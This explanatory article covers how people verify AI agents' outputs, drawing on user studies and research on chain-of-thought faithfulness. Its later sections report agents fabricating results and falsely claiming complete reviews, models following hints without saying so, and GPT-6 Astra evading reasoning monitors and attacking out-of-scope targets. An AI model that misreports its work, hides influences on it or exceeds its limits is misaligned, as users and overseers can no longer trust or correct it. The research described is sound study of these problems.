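# Questioning AI-produced work: how users check its method, its alternatives and its sources

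## What does it mean to question AI-produced work?

Questioning AI-produced work means checking a result that an AI system produced out of the user's sight before relying on it. The need arises mostly with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a search engine or a code interpreter. People use agents to compare prices, fill in forms, write software, analyse data and compile research reports. Users typically know what they requested and what came back, and have to decide on that basis whether to use the result. Most research on how people make this decision comes from human-computer interaction and builds on older studies of automation and explainable AI (methods that make a model's outputs understandable to people).

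*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented case. A teacher planning a field trip asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults. The teacher includes the ages because they expect youth tickets to be cheaper. When the agent returns a price, the teacher reviews its actions, confirms that the price matches the website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, it has to pay a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that all the children were state residents.

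A user in the teacher's position can ask how the agent obtained the result (its method), what else it could have done (the alternatives) and where the information came from (the sources). The teacher asked about method and sources and got satisfactory answers, since the agent had looked up the price and the website did list it. The teacher would have caught the error only by asking about alternatives. Learning that the price depended on residency would have been enough, because the teacher, unlike the agent, knew where the pupils lived. A close reading of the agent's steps might have turned up the word "resident", but the teacher would still have had to recognise it as a sign that the agent had made a choice. The experiment in the same paper suggests that people seldom recognise such choices unprompted.

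Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call an output task-valid if it is correct under the request as written, and user-valid if it is correct for what this particular user needs. The resident price was task-valid, since nothing in the request ruled it out, but it was not user-valid. The choice of ticket category was a decision point, a place in the work with more than one defensible choice. Better models do not eliminate decision points. Even an agent that never gave a task-invalid answer would lack facts about the user that nobody had supplied, and if it stopped to ask about every one, it would interrupt so often that there would be no point in delegating.

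Something similar to the teacher's case happened in a real study. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm several tasks to run on Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they visited four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault was a youth price that the agent had estimated because it could not find the real one. That happened six times, and three participants noticed.

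The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, the reverse of the teacher's problem. Two participants noticed this, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The researchers did not count this assumption as an error, since they accepted default choices unless a participant had specified something else. The ten wrong answers were therefore wrong even for the request as written, and considering where each user lived could not have reduced that number. Twelve people at one firm are too few to establish a general error rate, but they were all familiar with agents.

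Asking about method and sources could also have caught errors in that study. The agent's method was at fault in another task, which was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A question about sources came up in the aquarium task, when one participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

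A run is one execution of a delegated task, from the user's request to the finished output. The software around the agent keeps an execution log of the agent's actions and what its tools returned. Users usually see a shorter trace, which is whatever the interface shows about the run, such as steps, summaries, screenshots and citations. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong or unsuitable, and appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. "Correct" is harder to define when an output's validity depends on the user. For example, if two teachers accept the same resident price for their classes but only one has out-of-state pupils, only that teacher is overrelying on the agent.

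### Where the questions come from

Researchers were collecting users' questions well before today's agents existed. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what people want to know about context-aware systems, applications that sense a user's situation and act on it. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports that they crowdsourced questions from people who read scenarios about such applications, then sorted the questions into types. People wanted to know why the system had done something, why it had not done something else, how it worked and what would happen if circumstances changed. They also asked about its inputs and outputs, how certain it was and how to control it.

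Liao and colleagues started from the algorithms. They listed the forms of explanation that existing techniques could produce for a machine-learning model and matched each form to the questions it could answer, borrowing from Lim and Dey's types. The resulting question bank has nine categories. Four are familiar: how the model works overall, why it made this prediction, why it didn't make a different one, and what it would predict if the case were different. Two more cover what would have to change for the model to predict something else ("how to be that") and how much could change while the prediction stayed the same ("how to still be this"). The other three cover the model's input, output and performance.

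The researchers then tried the bank on 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who worked on products such as clinical decision support and supply-chain tools. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and 124 of them fell under the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46, such as "what is the summary of the article?", because they did not generalise to AI products. That is decent coverage, though the questions came from designers speaking for their users. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the bank into a procedure in which a product team starts with its users' questions and chooses explanation techniques to fit them.

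### From a single prediction to a long piece of work

The question bank assumes that the AI's output is compact. In the interviews, "prediction" meant the output on one case, whether a score, a classification, a recommendation or an answer. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, a common way to answer "why" is to list the features that most influenced the prediction, such as sneezing and a headache. To answer "what if", one changes a feature and sees what happens to the prediction. "Input" meant the data developers used to train the model, and the practitioners thought users asked about it mainly at the start, when deciding whether the system was any good.

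The same questions mean something different when asked about the teacher's agent. A useful answer to "why this price?" is a sequence of actions that includes the choice of a ticket category, not a list of weighted features. The input that matters most is the page the agent opened during the run. "Why not" and "what if" concern whole courses of action, each of which may open further choices, and trying one out can mean running the agent again. When users question a stretch of work, "how" becomes a question about its method, "why not" about its alternatives, and "input" about its sources.

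*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the user's position, from making each decision to overseeing a run in which the agent makes them. Its examples come from research. Dropping incomplete records from a dataset can be reasonable, but it also changes which population the analysis describes. Changing an evaluation criterion can alter the conclusion. A user may want a say in such choices even when the agent has made no mistake, but the evidence about them is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

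An agent can also act on the world, as the teacher's did when it bought the tickets. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that checking is still necessary when people stop supervising each step. Someone must settle beforehand what the agent may do, keep records while it works, and afterwards validate the result and repair any damage. They also point out that a concise result can compress a great many steps and hide the one that determined the outcome.

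They examined 63 documents, 46 of them research papers, to see how well public descriptions of agent systems cover all this. Forty documents clearly showed the tools agents use to act and 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 4 made clear whether the validator was independent of the agent, and only 2 made clear how to recover from a wrong action. They chose the documents for their detail, and undisclosed safeguards may exist. Still, it is much easier to learn from these documents what an agent can do than how anyone would check or undo its actions.

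### Four ways of checking

Someone holding a finished result can redo the work, test the output, inspect the process or ask the system.

Redoing the work is the check that depends least on the agent, but it uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) observe in *HANSEL* that people delegate tedious tasks they could do themselves, which is also why they prefer to check at the end rather than watch throughout. Redoing the work can also miss an error if the person makes the same unexamined choice as the agent. For example, a teacher who took the first price on the page could have ended up with the resident rate again.

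Testing the output means checking it against a standard, such as a budget, a website or a suite of automated tests. This is quick once the standard exists, but it misses whatever the standard leaves out. The teacher's price passed two such tests. Sun and colleagues built SilentSwap, a set of 500 software changes that existing tests fail to catch. They started with projects that had detailed documentation and working tests, and changed five documented behaviours in each. The existing tests had to pass before and after every change, while a new test written for that behaviour had to pass before the change and fail after it. In their illustration, a scoring program that should count only exact matches counts answers with a similar meaning instead, so it still produces a score, but not the one the documentation describes. SilentSwap shows that software can pass its tests even when its behaviour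 has changed, but not how often agents cause this in ordinary use.

Inspecting how an AI reached its answer takes reading time. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled each step in 96 runs by web-browsing agents according to whether a person would need it to trace or verify the answer. The average run had 12.26 steps and visited 5.18 pages, but only 3.09 of those steps and 2.20 of those pages counted as evidence. The rest was scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Labelling the runs took about 20 hours. The runs came from 2025 models on fairly short web tasks, so a longer job for a current agent probably leaves far more to read.

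Shorter traces can omit or misreport what the agent did. A source link may open the page without the filters and sort order the agent had applied, and a summary of the agent's reasoning can describe a successful search when the agent failed to set the right filter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that when a trace is cumbersome, people either skimp on checking or spend longer on it than the task itself would have taken them. They also found that participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, a reason the teacher could have given too. Even a complete trace covers only the path the agent took, so the reader has to think of the alternatives.

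Asking the system is the easiest check because it takes only one typed question. The reply is an after-the-fact explanation from the model, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that did the work may then also supply the validation and the statement of confidence. If the teacher had asked "Is this the right price?", the system could easily have answered yes. It would have been better to ask "What did you assume about the children?", provided that the answer was faithful, meaning that it named what had actually produced the price.

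## How do people review AI work in practice?

Typed questions leave a record, so they are the easiest form of checking for an AI provider to count. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, did this in its AI Fluency Index. It took 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week on its chat site, Claude.ai, and looked for eleven behaviours it associates with skilled use, including checking a fact and asking Claude to explain its rationale. A Claude model classified each behaviour as present or absent. The main text dates the week to January 2026, but a footnote gives January 2025.

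In 1,209 of the conversations (12.3%), Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction than users in the other 8,621. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1). The relative size of these differences depends on how common each behavior was in the other conversations. A drop of 3.1 points would be a fall of about half if users questioned the reasoning in 6% of those conversations, but only about a twentieth if they did so in 60%.

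Anthropic suggests several explanations. Users may treat polished work as finished. They may request artifacts for tasks where appearance or function matters more than facts, such as designing an interface. They may also check the work outside the chat, where the classifiers cannot detect it, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. If the last explanation is right, users who ask Claude few questions about a program may still be testing it thoroughly.

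Conversations in which users refined the work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Yet artifact conversations involved more refinement and less questioning than the rest. Perhaps people refine artifacts mainly by requesting changes, without asking how Claude arrived at the current version. The data are correlational, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

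Watching people work reveals questions they never type. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who had never used an agent, though most used chatbots often. They thought aloud while trying to plan a holiday, make a slide deck or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two commercial agents available in 2025. Many did not know what the agents could do or why Operator kept handing control of the browser back to them. Several doubted the information they received, especially when a figure conflicted with what they already believed or seemed too good to be true.

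Some participants wanted the agent to ask them questions, and noticed when it passed a decision point without doing so. One complained that it had planned a trip without asking whether they wanted one bed or two, and another was waiting for it to ask for more information about the slides. Participants also asked for a pause or stop button. Some wanted progress updates so they could oversee the work, while others wanted only the finished output. People in both groups found the logs hard to read because dense, uniform text hid the important steps.

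### Reading the procedure and looking at the data

These participants checked the AI's work only in the course of finishing a task. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company and gave them the sole task of checking analyses by Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis tool. The errors came from 2023 models, and current models may fail in different places.

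The researchers built a design probe, a prototype for observing behaviour rather than a product to evaluate. One panel showed the AI's explanation and code, and another showed the original data, the intermediate table from each step and the result, which the analysts could sort and filter. In the scenario, an intern had used an AI assistant and was unsure of the answer. Eight of the ten main tasks contained an error, and the practice task also contained one to keep the analysts alert. The analysts could not ask the AI follow-up questions, because the researchers wanted to study checking separately from prompt-writing skill.

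The study produced 52 workflows, each running from the start of checking to a verdict. In 41 of them, the analyst began with the procedure, reading the explanation or code to find out what the AI had done. They often opened a data table too, but mainly to follow the steps. Analysts often used the data to test a suspicion they already had. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem without yet confirming an error, and on 17 of those they then examined the data itself. In 13 of those 17 cases, they switched to the data from the procedure.

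Many of the checks were quick and required only a rough idea of what the answer should look like. One analyst wanted to see whether the percentages added up to 100. Another thought that 2,800 flights in a day seemed high, and a third spotted *Jurassic World* in a list that should have contained Bollywood films. Others scanned a column for odd values or compared a few results with the original table.

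Reading the AI's explanation and code wrongly reassured two analysts. One task was to find how many items bought in November were returned to the seller. The AI counted the units returned, but the researchers wanted the number of different products, as specified in a fuller description of the goal that the AI never saw. One analyst worked through the original data by hand, using the AI's explanation and code as a guide, and so made the same mistake. The analyst then accepted the AI's result when it matched. The other analyst distrusted a result table at first but came to trust it after comparing it with the explanation and code.

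People's backgrounds also affected how they checked. Two software engineers treated the task as a code review, while people accustomed to large datasets examined the tables. Some who did not know Python translated the steps into a language they knew, such as SQL, which is the standard language for querying databases.

In ordinary office work, people describe a wider range of checks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. In free-text answers, 125 said they checked the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 said they compared it with outside sources or their own expertise. Only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. Some people may have made checks they did not mention, so these counts may be too low.

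### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

The same survey also examined when people think critically. Participants gave 936 examples of using AI for work and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%). For each example, they also rated their confidence on five-point scales that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the output.

Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how different factors related to the odds that a person reported critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in the AI for the particular task went with roughly half the odds (coefficient −0.69). Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability went with about 30% higher odds (0.26), and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output went with about 36% higher odds (0.31). General trust in generative AI had no detectable effect.

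This does not prove that confidence makes people careless. The survey did not grade outputs, so a worker who skipped the check may have been right to. The effect could also run the other way, since someone who examines outputs closely and finds faults will lose confidence in the tool. "Critical thinking" also covered more than checking, as some participants counted setting goals or improving a prompt.

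The answers are also self-reports. Participants answered yes or no after reading examples of what critical thinking with AI might look like, which may have encouraged them to recognise it in their own work. All of them came from Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and used AI at work at least once a week. Above all, people cannot report an assumption they failed to notice, so a worker could truthfully describe a careful review that missed the only choice that mattered.

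### Deciding to delegate and deciding to adopt

An agent's user first decides whether to delegate a task, without any output to judge, and later decides whether to use the result. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions separately in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using quiz tournaments. Twenty-three experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16 systems. The matches yielded 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to use the result.

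Teams could delegate to AIs on questions that any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team points and barred it from answering again. Nobody reviewed an AI's answer before it counted, but a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence.

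The researchers compared the muting decisions with the best possible ones in hindsight. Teams muted an AI too late 73% of the time, when it might already have lost them points. Even so, eight of the nine teams earned more points per game than they would have with their AIs active throughout.

For the adoption questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from both AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final one. A researcher watched the recordings and noted what the players relied on when they revised an answer. Players relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, an explanation in 4.4% and a confidence score in 2.2%. Following agreement always led to a correct answer in this tournament, while following confidence scores did so 52.3% of the time.

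An AI's agreement was much less helpful when the team was already wrong. In July 2026, Gor and colleagues reported that teams in that situation failed to adopt an available correct answer 60.7% of the time (an earlier version gives 64.5%). When teams did use explanations, they were swayed partly by superficial features. Whether an explanation contained quotations predicted with 70% accuracy which answer a team would choose, but the coherence of its reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was correct.

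In about half of the adoption decisions, teams had no answer or little confidence in one. They then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Someone who receives a finished report from an agent is probably more like these teams than like a team with a firm answer of its own. In other respects, the tournament made it easy to judge an AI. Answers were short, so agreement was obvious, and on the interruptible questions mistakes became clear immediately. The players were experts, the questions targeted known AI weaknesses, and the systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

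### After an agent fails

In ordinary agent use, people can respond to repeated failures in ways similar to muting, such as tightening their instructions, withdrawing permissions or starting to check by hand. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures reported on Reddit into 23 categories, such as ignoring an instruction, going beyond the task and reporting an action that never happened. They then showed scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced agent users. Each participant considered five categories and described how they would respond, immediately and in the longer term.

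One participant's agent changed more than it was asked to. The participant inspected the changes, discarded them and redid the fix by hand. Later they wrote explicit limits into their instructions and began reading every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

Among people who had experienced the failure in question, the most common longer-term response was to change the instructions (36% of the measures they described). They tended to restrict permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority. They turned to manual checking mainly when an agent had misrepresented something or had only appeared to succeed, for example by skipping tests it was supposed to make pass. A false report gives users reason to doubt later reports, and better instructions do little to remove that doubt.

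Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did participants who only found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. Some of this difference may come from learning, but some is probably due to selection, because people can report only the failures they noticed, and anyone who had given up on agents would not have qualified for the study. Participants also expected the most serious categories of failure to be the hardest to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, although this reflects what they expected, not what they could detect.

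People's memory of AI failures is also unreliable. When Mittal and colleagues first asked their 73 participants for an example of a delegation failure, without any prompting, only 36 described a specific one. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

New users can miss a failure while it is happening. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent, Operator. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything was wrong. Some blamed their computer's settings or thought they had made a mistake.

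Supervising an AI agent can itself leave users dissatisfied. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The model labeled what mattered to the writer of each post, such as autonomy or affordability, and whether the writer got it. Users mostly got what mattered to them when they described what the agent delivered, but mostly did not when they described the work of supervising it. People with complaints may be more likely to post, but that alone would not explain why users were happier with the results than with the oversight.

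### When people ask and when they stop

People start questioning AI work when something conflicts with their expectations. For example, the price may seem too good, the flight count may seem too high, or the agent may book a kind of room the traveller would not have chosen. High stakes can also prompt a check before anything looks wrong. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 116 of the 319 workers said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, such as faulty code or, for one pharmacist, a possible suspension.

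Workers gave more varied reasons for not asking. Eighty-three mentioned trusting the AI, and 55 said the task was trivial. Another 44 lacked the time, and 11 did not think checking was their job, among them a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text. A further 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they did not know the subject well enough. Telling them to be more careful would not help much, since they would still have nothing to compare the answer with.

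When people do check AI work, they tend to stop once they find a match. The trivia teams relied on two AIs giving the same answer, and one of Gu and colleagues' analysts was reassured because the AI took exactly the steps the analyst would have taken. A match is weaker evidence if the AI's work shaped what the person expected. An estimate made before seeing that work can expose a mistake, but one made using the AI's explanation may repeat it, as happened with the November returns.

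Users have no reason to question a choice that doesn't conflict with anything they have in mind, such as the resident price in the teacher's case.

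## Can a system's own account of its work be believed?

A user can ask the agent how it reached a result even when nothing looks wrong. The model writes its reply from scratch, though the reply may sound like someone remembering the work. The model can draw only on its training and its context, which is the text the software gives it as input each time it writes.

Suppose the teacher asks, "How did you get this price?" The software adds the question to the conversation and sends the model the context, which normally contains the teacher's request and the agent's earlier messages. It may also contain the ticket page text that the browser tool returned and the reasoning the model wrote before settling on a price. After a long run, the software may have cut the reasoning or replaced the early steps with a short summary to save space. The model then writes a reply that fits what remains in the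 context.

If the ticket page is still in the context, the model can find the word "resident" and tell the teacher what it assumed. If only a summary with the total price remains, nothing connects the price to residency. The model might reply that it no longer has the details. Or it might describe how anyone would look up a ticket price, and the teacher couldn't tell that description from a true account. The teacher's tone can also affect the reply, because models sometimes give in when users push back.

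Some agents pass parts of a job to subagents and see only what the subagents report back, so they may have even less evidence to go on. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### The log, the reasoning and the explanation

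The agent's reply to the teacher is an after-the-fact explanation. A run can also produce an execution log and recorded reasoning, and each of the three is evidence of something different.

The execution log is the best evidence of what the agent did, because the model does not write it and cannot normally add a page visit that never happened. The teacher could use the log to confirm that the agent opened the official ticket page and to see what text the page returned. But she could not learn from it why the agent took the resident price, or whether the word "resident" influenced the choice.

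Recorded reasoning can help explain the choice, since the model writes it before the answer and the answer partly depends on it. If it contains a sentence such as "assume the children are residents", the teacher has found the error. Otherwise, the teacher has learned little, because a model can act on an assumption without writing it down.

An after-the-fact explanation is weaker evidence than either, but it is the only account that responds to the user's own question. It can also point to the page or step that mattered, which saves the user from reading the whole log. The teacher can then check that page, so the explanation can be helpful even if the teacher doesn't trust it.

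A model's explanation of its work can be wrong even when the work is short and all of it is still in the context. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who study the computations inside models reported that a model had computed a sum one way but described using the method children learn at school. The model could not look up what it had done, because its internal computation never appears as text in its context. It had presumably seen many descriptions of the school method in training.

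### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

A system's recorded reasoning, usually called its *chain of thought*, is closer to the work than an account given afterwards, and many researchers have treated it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) counted how many papers presented it as a way of making models interpretable. In medical AI, 38% of papers did so (16 of 42), as did 63% of those on autonomous systems (17 of 27), compared with an average of 25%. The paper argues against this practice because the written reasoning often differs from the process that produced the answer.

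In ordinary use it is hard to check whether a model's written reasoning names what influenced its answer, because nobody knows what the influences were. Researchers get round this by adding an influence themselves. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* summarises their result: the feature affected the models' answers, but none of the written reasoning mentioned it.

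In 2025, Anthropic ran a related test of whether reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer, would mention hints they had used. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), both studies showed that a hint can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question even if the reasoning never refers to it. The paper suggests several ways this could happen. A hint might lead the model into reasoning it would otherwise treat as flawed, or it might slightly bias many steps. A careful reader could catch an obvious leap of logic but would find it much harder to spot a slight bias spread over many sentences.

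More recent tests examine a model's reasoning separately from its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download) exam-style questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then checked both the reasoning and the answer for any acknowledgement of the hint. Only 11.8% of these cases had no acknowledgement in either place, but more than half had none in the answer, so anyone who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence.

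The type of hint made a large difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8% of cases. When it was of a kind Young classed as unethical, they acknowledged it only in their reasoning in 62.7% of cases. The differences between models were even larger. The gap between reasoning and answer appeared in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

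*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. These rates come from keyword matching, which the paper treats as only a rough guide. Its estimate of overall faithfulness was 69.7% with a Claude model as judge, but 82.6% with an automated pipeline that combined text patterns with another model. Any single percentage for how often models are faithful therefore depends partly on what counts as an acknowledgement.

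In these experiments the influence came from the question, whereas *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) put it in the model's recorded reasoning. The researchers inserted a fragment that told the model to leave out something a good answer would include, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others were extreme, such as a declared hatred of humans. The fragment affected the output, but the model did not disclose this when tested, so a user who relied on its explanation would not have learned of the influence.

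These results give users reason to read the recorded reasoning when it is available. An explanation in the answer is a poor substitute, and something may have influenced the answer even if neither the reasoning nor the explanation mentions it. The experiments used short questions with hints that researchers had chosen, so their percentages do not apply to long agent tasks.

### When the task requires reasoning

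One reply to the hint experiments is that the models did not need to reason. A model can follow a hint such as "I think the answer is A" immediately, then write reasoning to justify the choice. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this explains the earlier failures, and that reasoning becomes informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found support for this view by giving models questions they could answer only by using a clue. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it. This is an easier standard to meet than faithfulness, because a monitor that knows what to look for can detect the use of a clue from indirect signs,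 whereas a user would want the reasoning to mention the clue explicitly.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the term "necessary" is too broad, because a task can require written reasoning even if some factors affect the answer without being written down. For example, a model might need to write out a conversion of laboratory values before it can diagnose a patient, yet take the patient's age into account without mentioning it.

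The researchers tested this on difficult classification tasks, including choosing among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient and choosing among 48 illnesses from an interview transcript. For each fact under study, they ran the model many times with that fact in the prompt and many times without it. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, so its reasoning cannot have merely justified an answer it already had.

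Their measure compares how often a fact mattered with how often the reasoning said so. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that reach the correct answer with the fact in the prompt, and *p*₀ the share without it. Then

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

is the minimum share of correct answers that depended on the fact (if *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, *R* is zero). If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, *R* is 0.2, so sex mattered in at least a fifth of the correct answers. The score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning actively uses the fact, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If only 2% of the reasoning used the patient's sex, the score would be 0.1. The researchers calculated scores only where the fact raised the model's success rate by more than 8 percentage points.

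In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the record's "query on thyroxine" field influenced at least 24%. Both had scores close to zero. In the other medical task, sex and age also had scores well below 1. The models often restated all of a patient's details at the start without using them afterwards, and the researchers did not count this as acknowledging an influence. A reader would see that the patient was female but not that this had affected the diagnosis.

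The researchers also tested whether these facts affected the answer only at the last moment, after the reasoning was complete. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the model settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt without changing the reasoning. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, even though the fact was not mentioned there.

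These experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. They also measure influence across many runs, so they cannot identify which particular answer depended on the patient's sex. Even so, they considerably narrow the reply's scope. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning will reveal an influence when the model must reason about that influence at length, and they think the DeepMind experiments very likely met this condition.

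An assumption such as the one about the children's residency probably would not meet that condition. The agent could take the first child price on the page without working anything out, even if the rest of the task required a lot of reasoning. Recorded reasoning is more likely to show how an agent solved a hard problem than which default it adopted.

### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

How much a model has to write down also depends on how much it can do without writing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that another system was less able to detect misbehaviour from the evidence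 the model left, including its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, and that it had more control over what its reasoning contained. In one evaluation, when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it, and it occasionally evaded monitors that had access only to the reasoning. This control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. OpenAI was still looking for the cause, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning through grading.

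Most of the evidence comes from adversarial tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. Ordinary users don't give such instructions. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. The ability to work without reasoning matters more for ordinary users. If reasoning is informative mainly when a model needs it, a model that needs it less has less need to write out its steps. OpenAI does not currently plan to let users switch off Astra's reasoning, but a model can leave steps out even when reasoning is on.

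Future designs may make a system's reasoning harder to check. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, an architecture that can repeat internal processing before producing text. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further until reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI was quite confident that the architecture had not caused Astra's increased control over its reasoning.

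Recorded reasoning can also be a poor guide to what a system does next. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises and read its reasoning from a set of runs in which it was especially likely to exceed its instructions. Astra considered the limits of the exercise in every run, but often went on to attack targets outside them. Someone who read only the reasoning might have found this attention to the limits reassuring, but the execution log would have shown the attacks. Astra also often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and the Institute did not know how far this affected Astra's actions.

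### Reports of work that never happened

Users can check claims about actions more easily than claims about reasons, because they can look for the action in the execution log. In 2025 Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported that OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Later that year, Guo, Liu and colleagues tested agents built on 11 models in situations where something prevented them from doing the task as asked (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*). The agents typically did not report the problem and instead guessed results, ran unsupported simulations, replaced an unavailable source with another or fabricated files. Changing the prompt reduced this behaviour only slightly.

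Researchers had put obstacles in those agents' way. Smyth and colleagues studied what agents report when they could have done the whole task. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's context window. The prompts asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to hide anything.

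The researchers then compared each final report with the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review. In another 213 it did not mention the gap, and in only 152 did it disclose it. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

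Omissions were sometimes more common than false claims. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it didn't mention the missing files. Checking those 54 reports for false statements would have turned up none about coverage. Asking "Which files did you not open?" would at least have raised the subject, although the study did not test how agents answer follow-up questions.

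The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Requiring agents to use subagents increased coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A language model judged whether each report was misleading, and the study covered only file reviews, so its rates may not hold for other work. Its central comparison is still unusually clear, because the tool records showed which files the agent had opened and the misleading reports contradicted or ignored those records. The records made the misreports detectable, but better record-keeping would not have prevented them.

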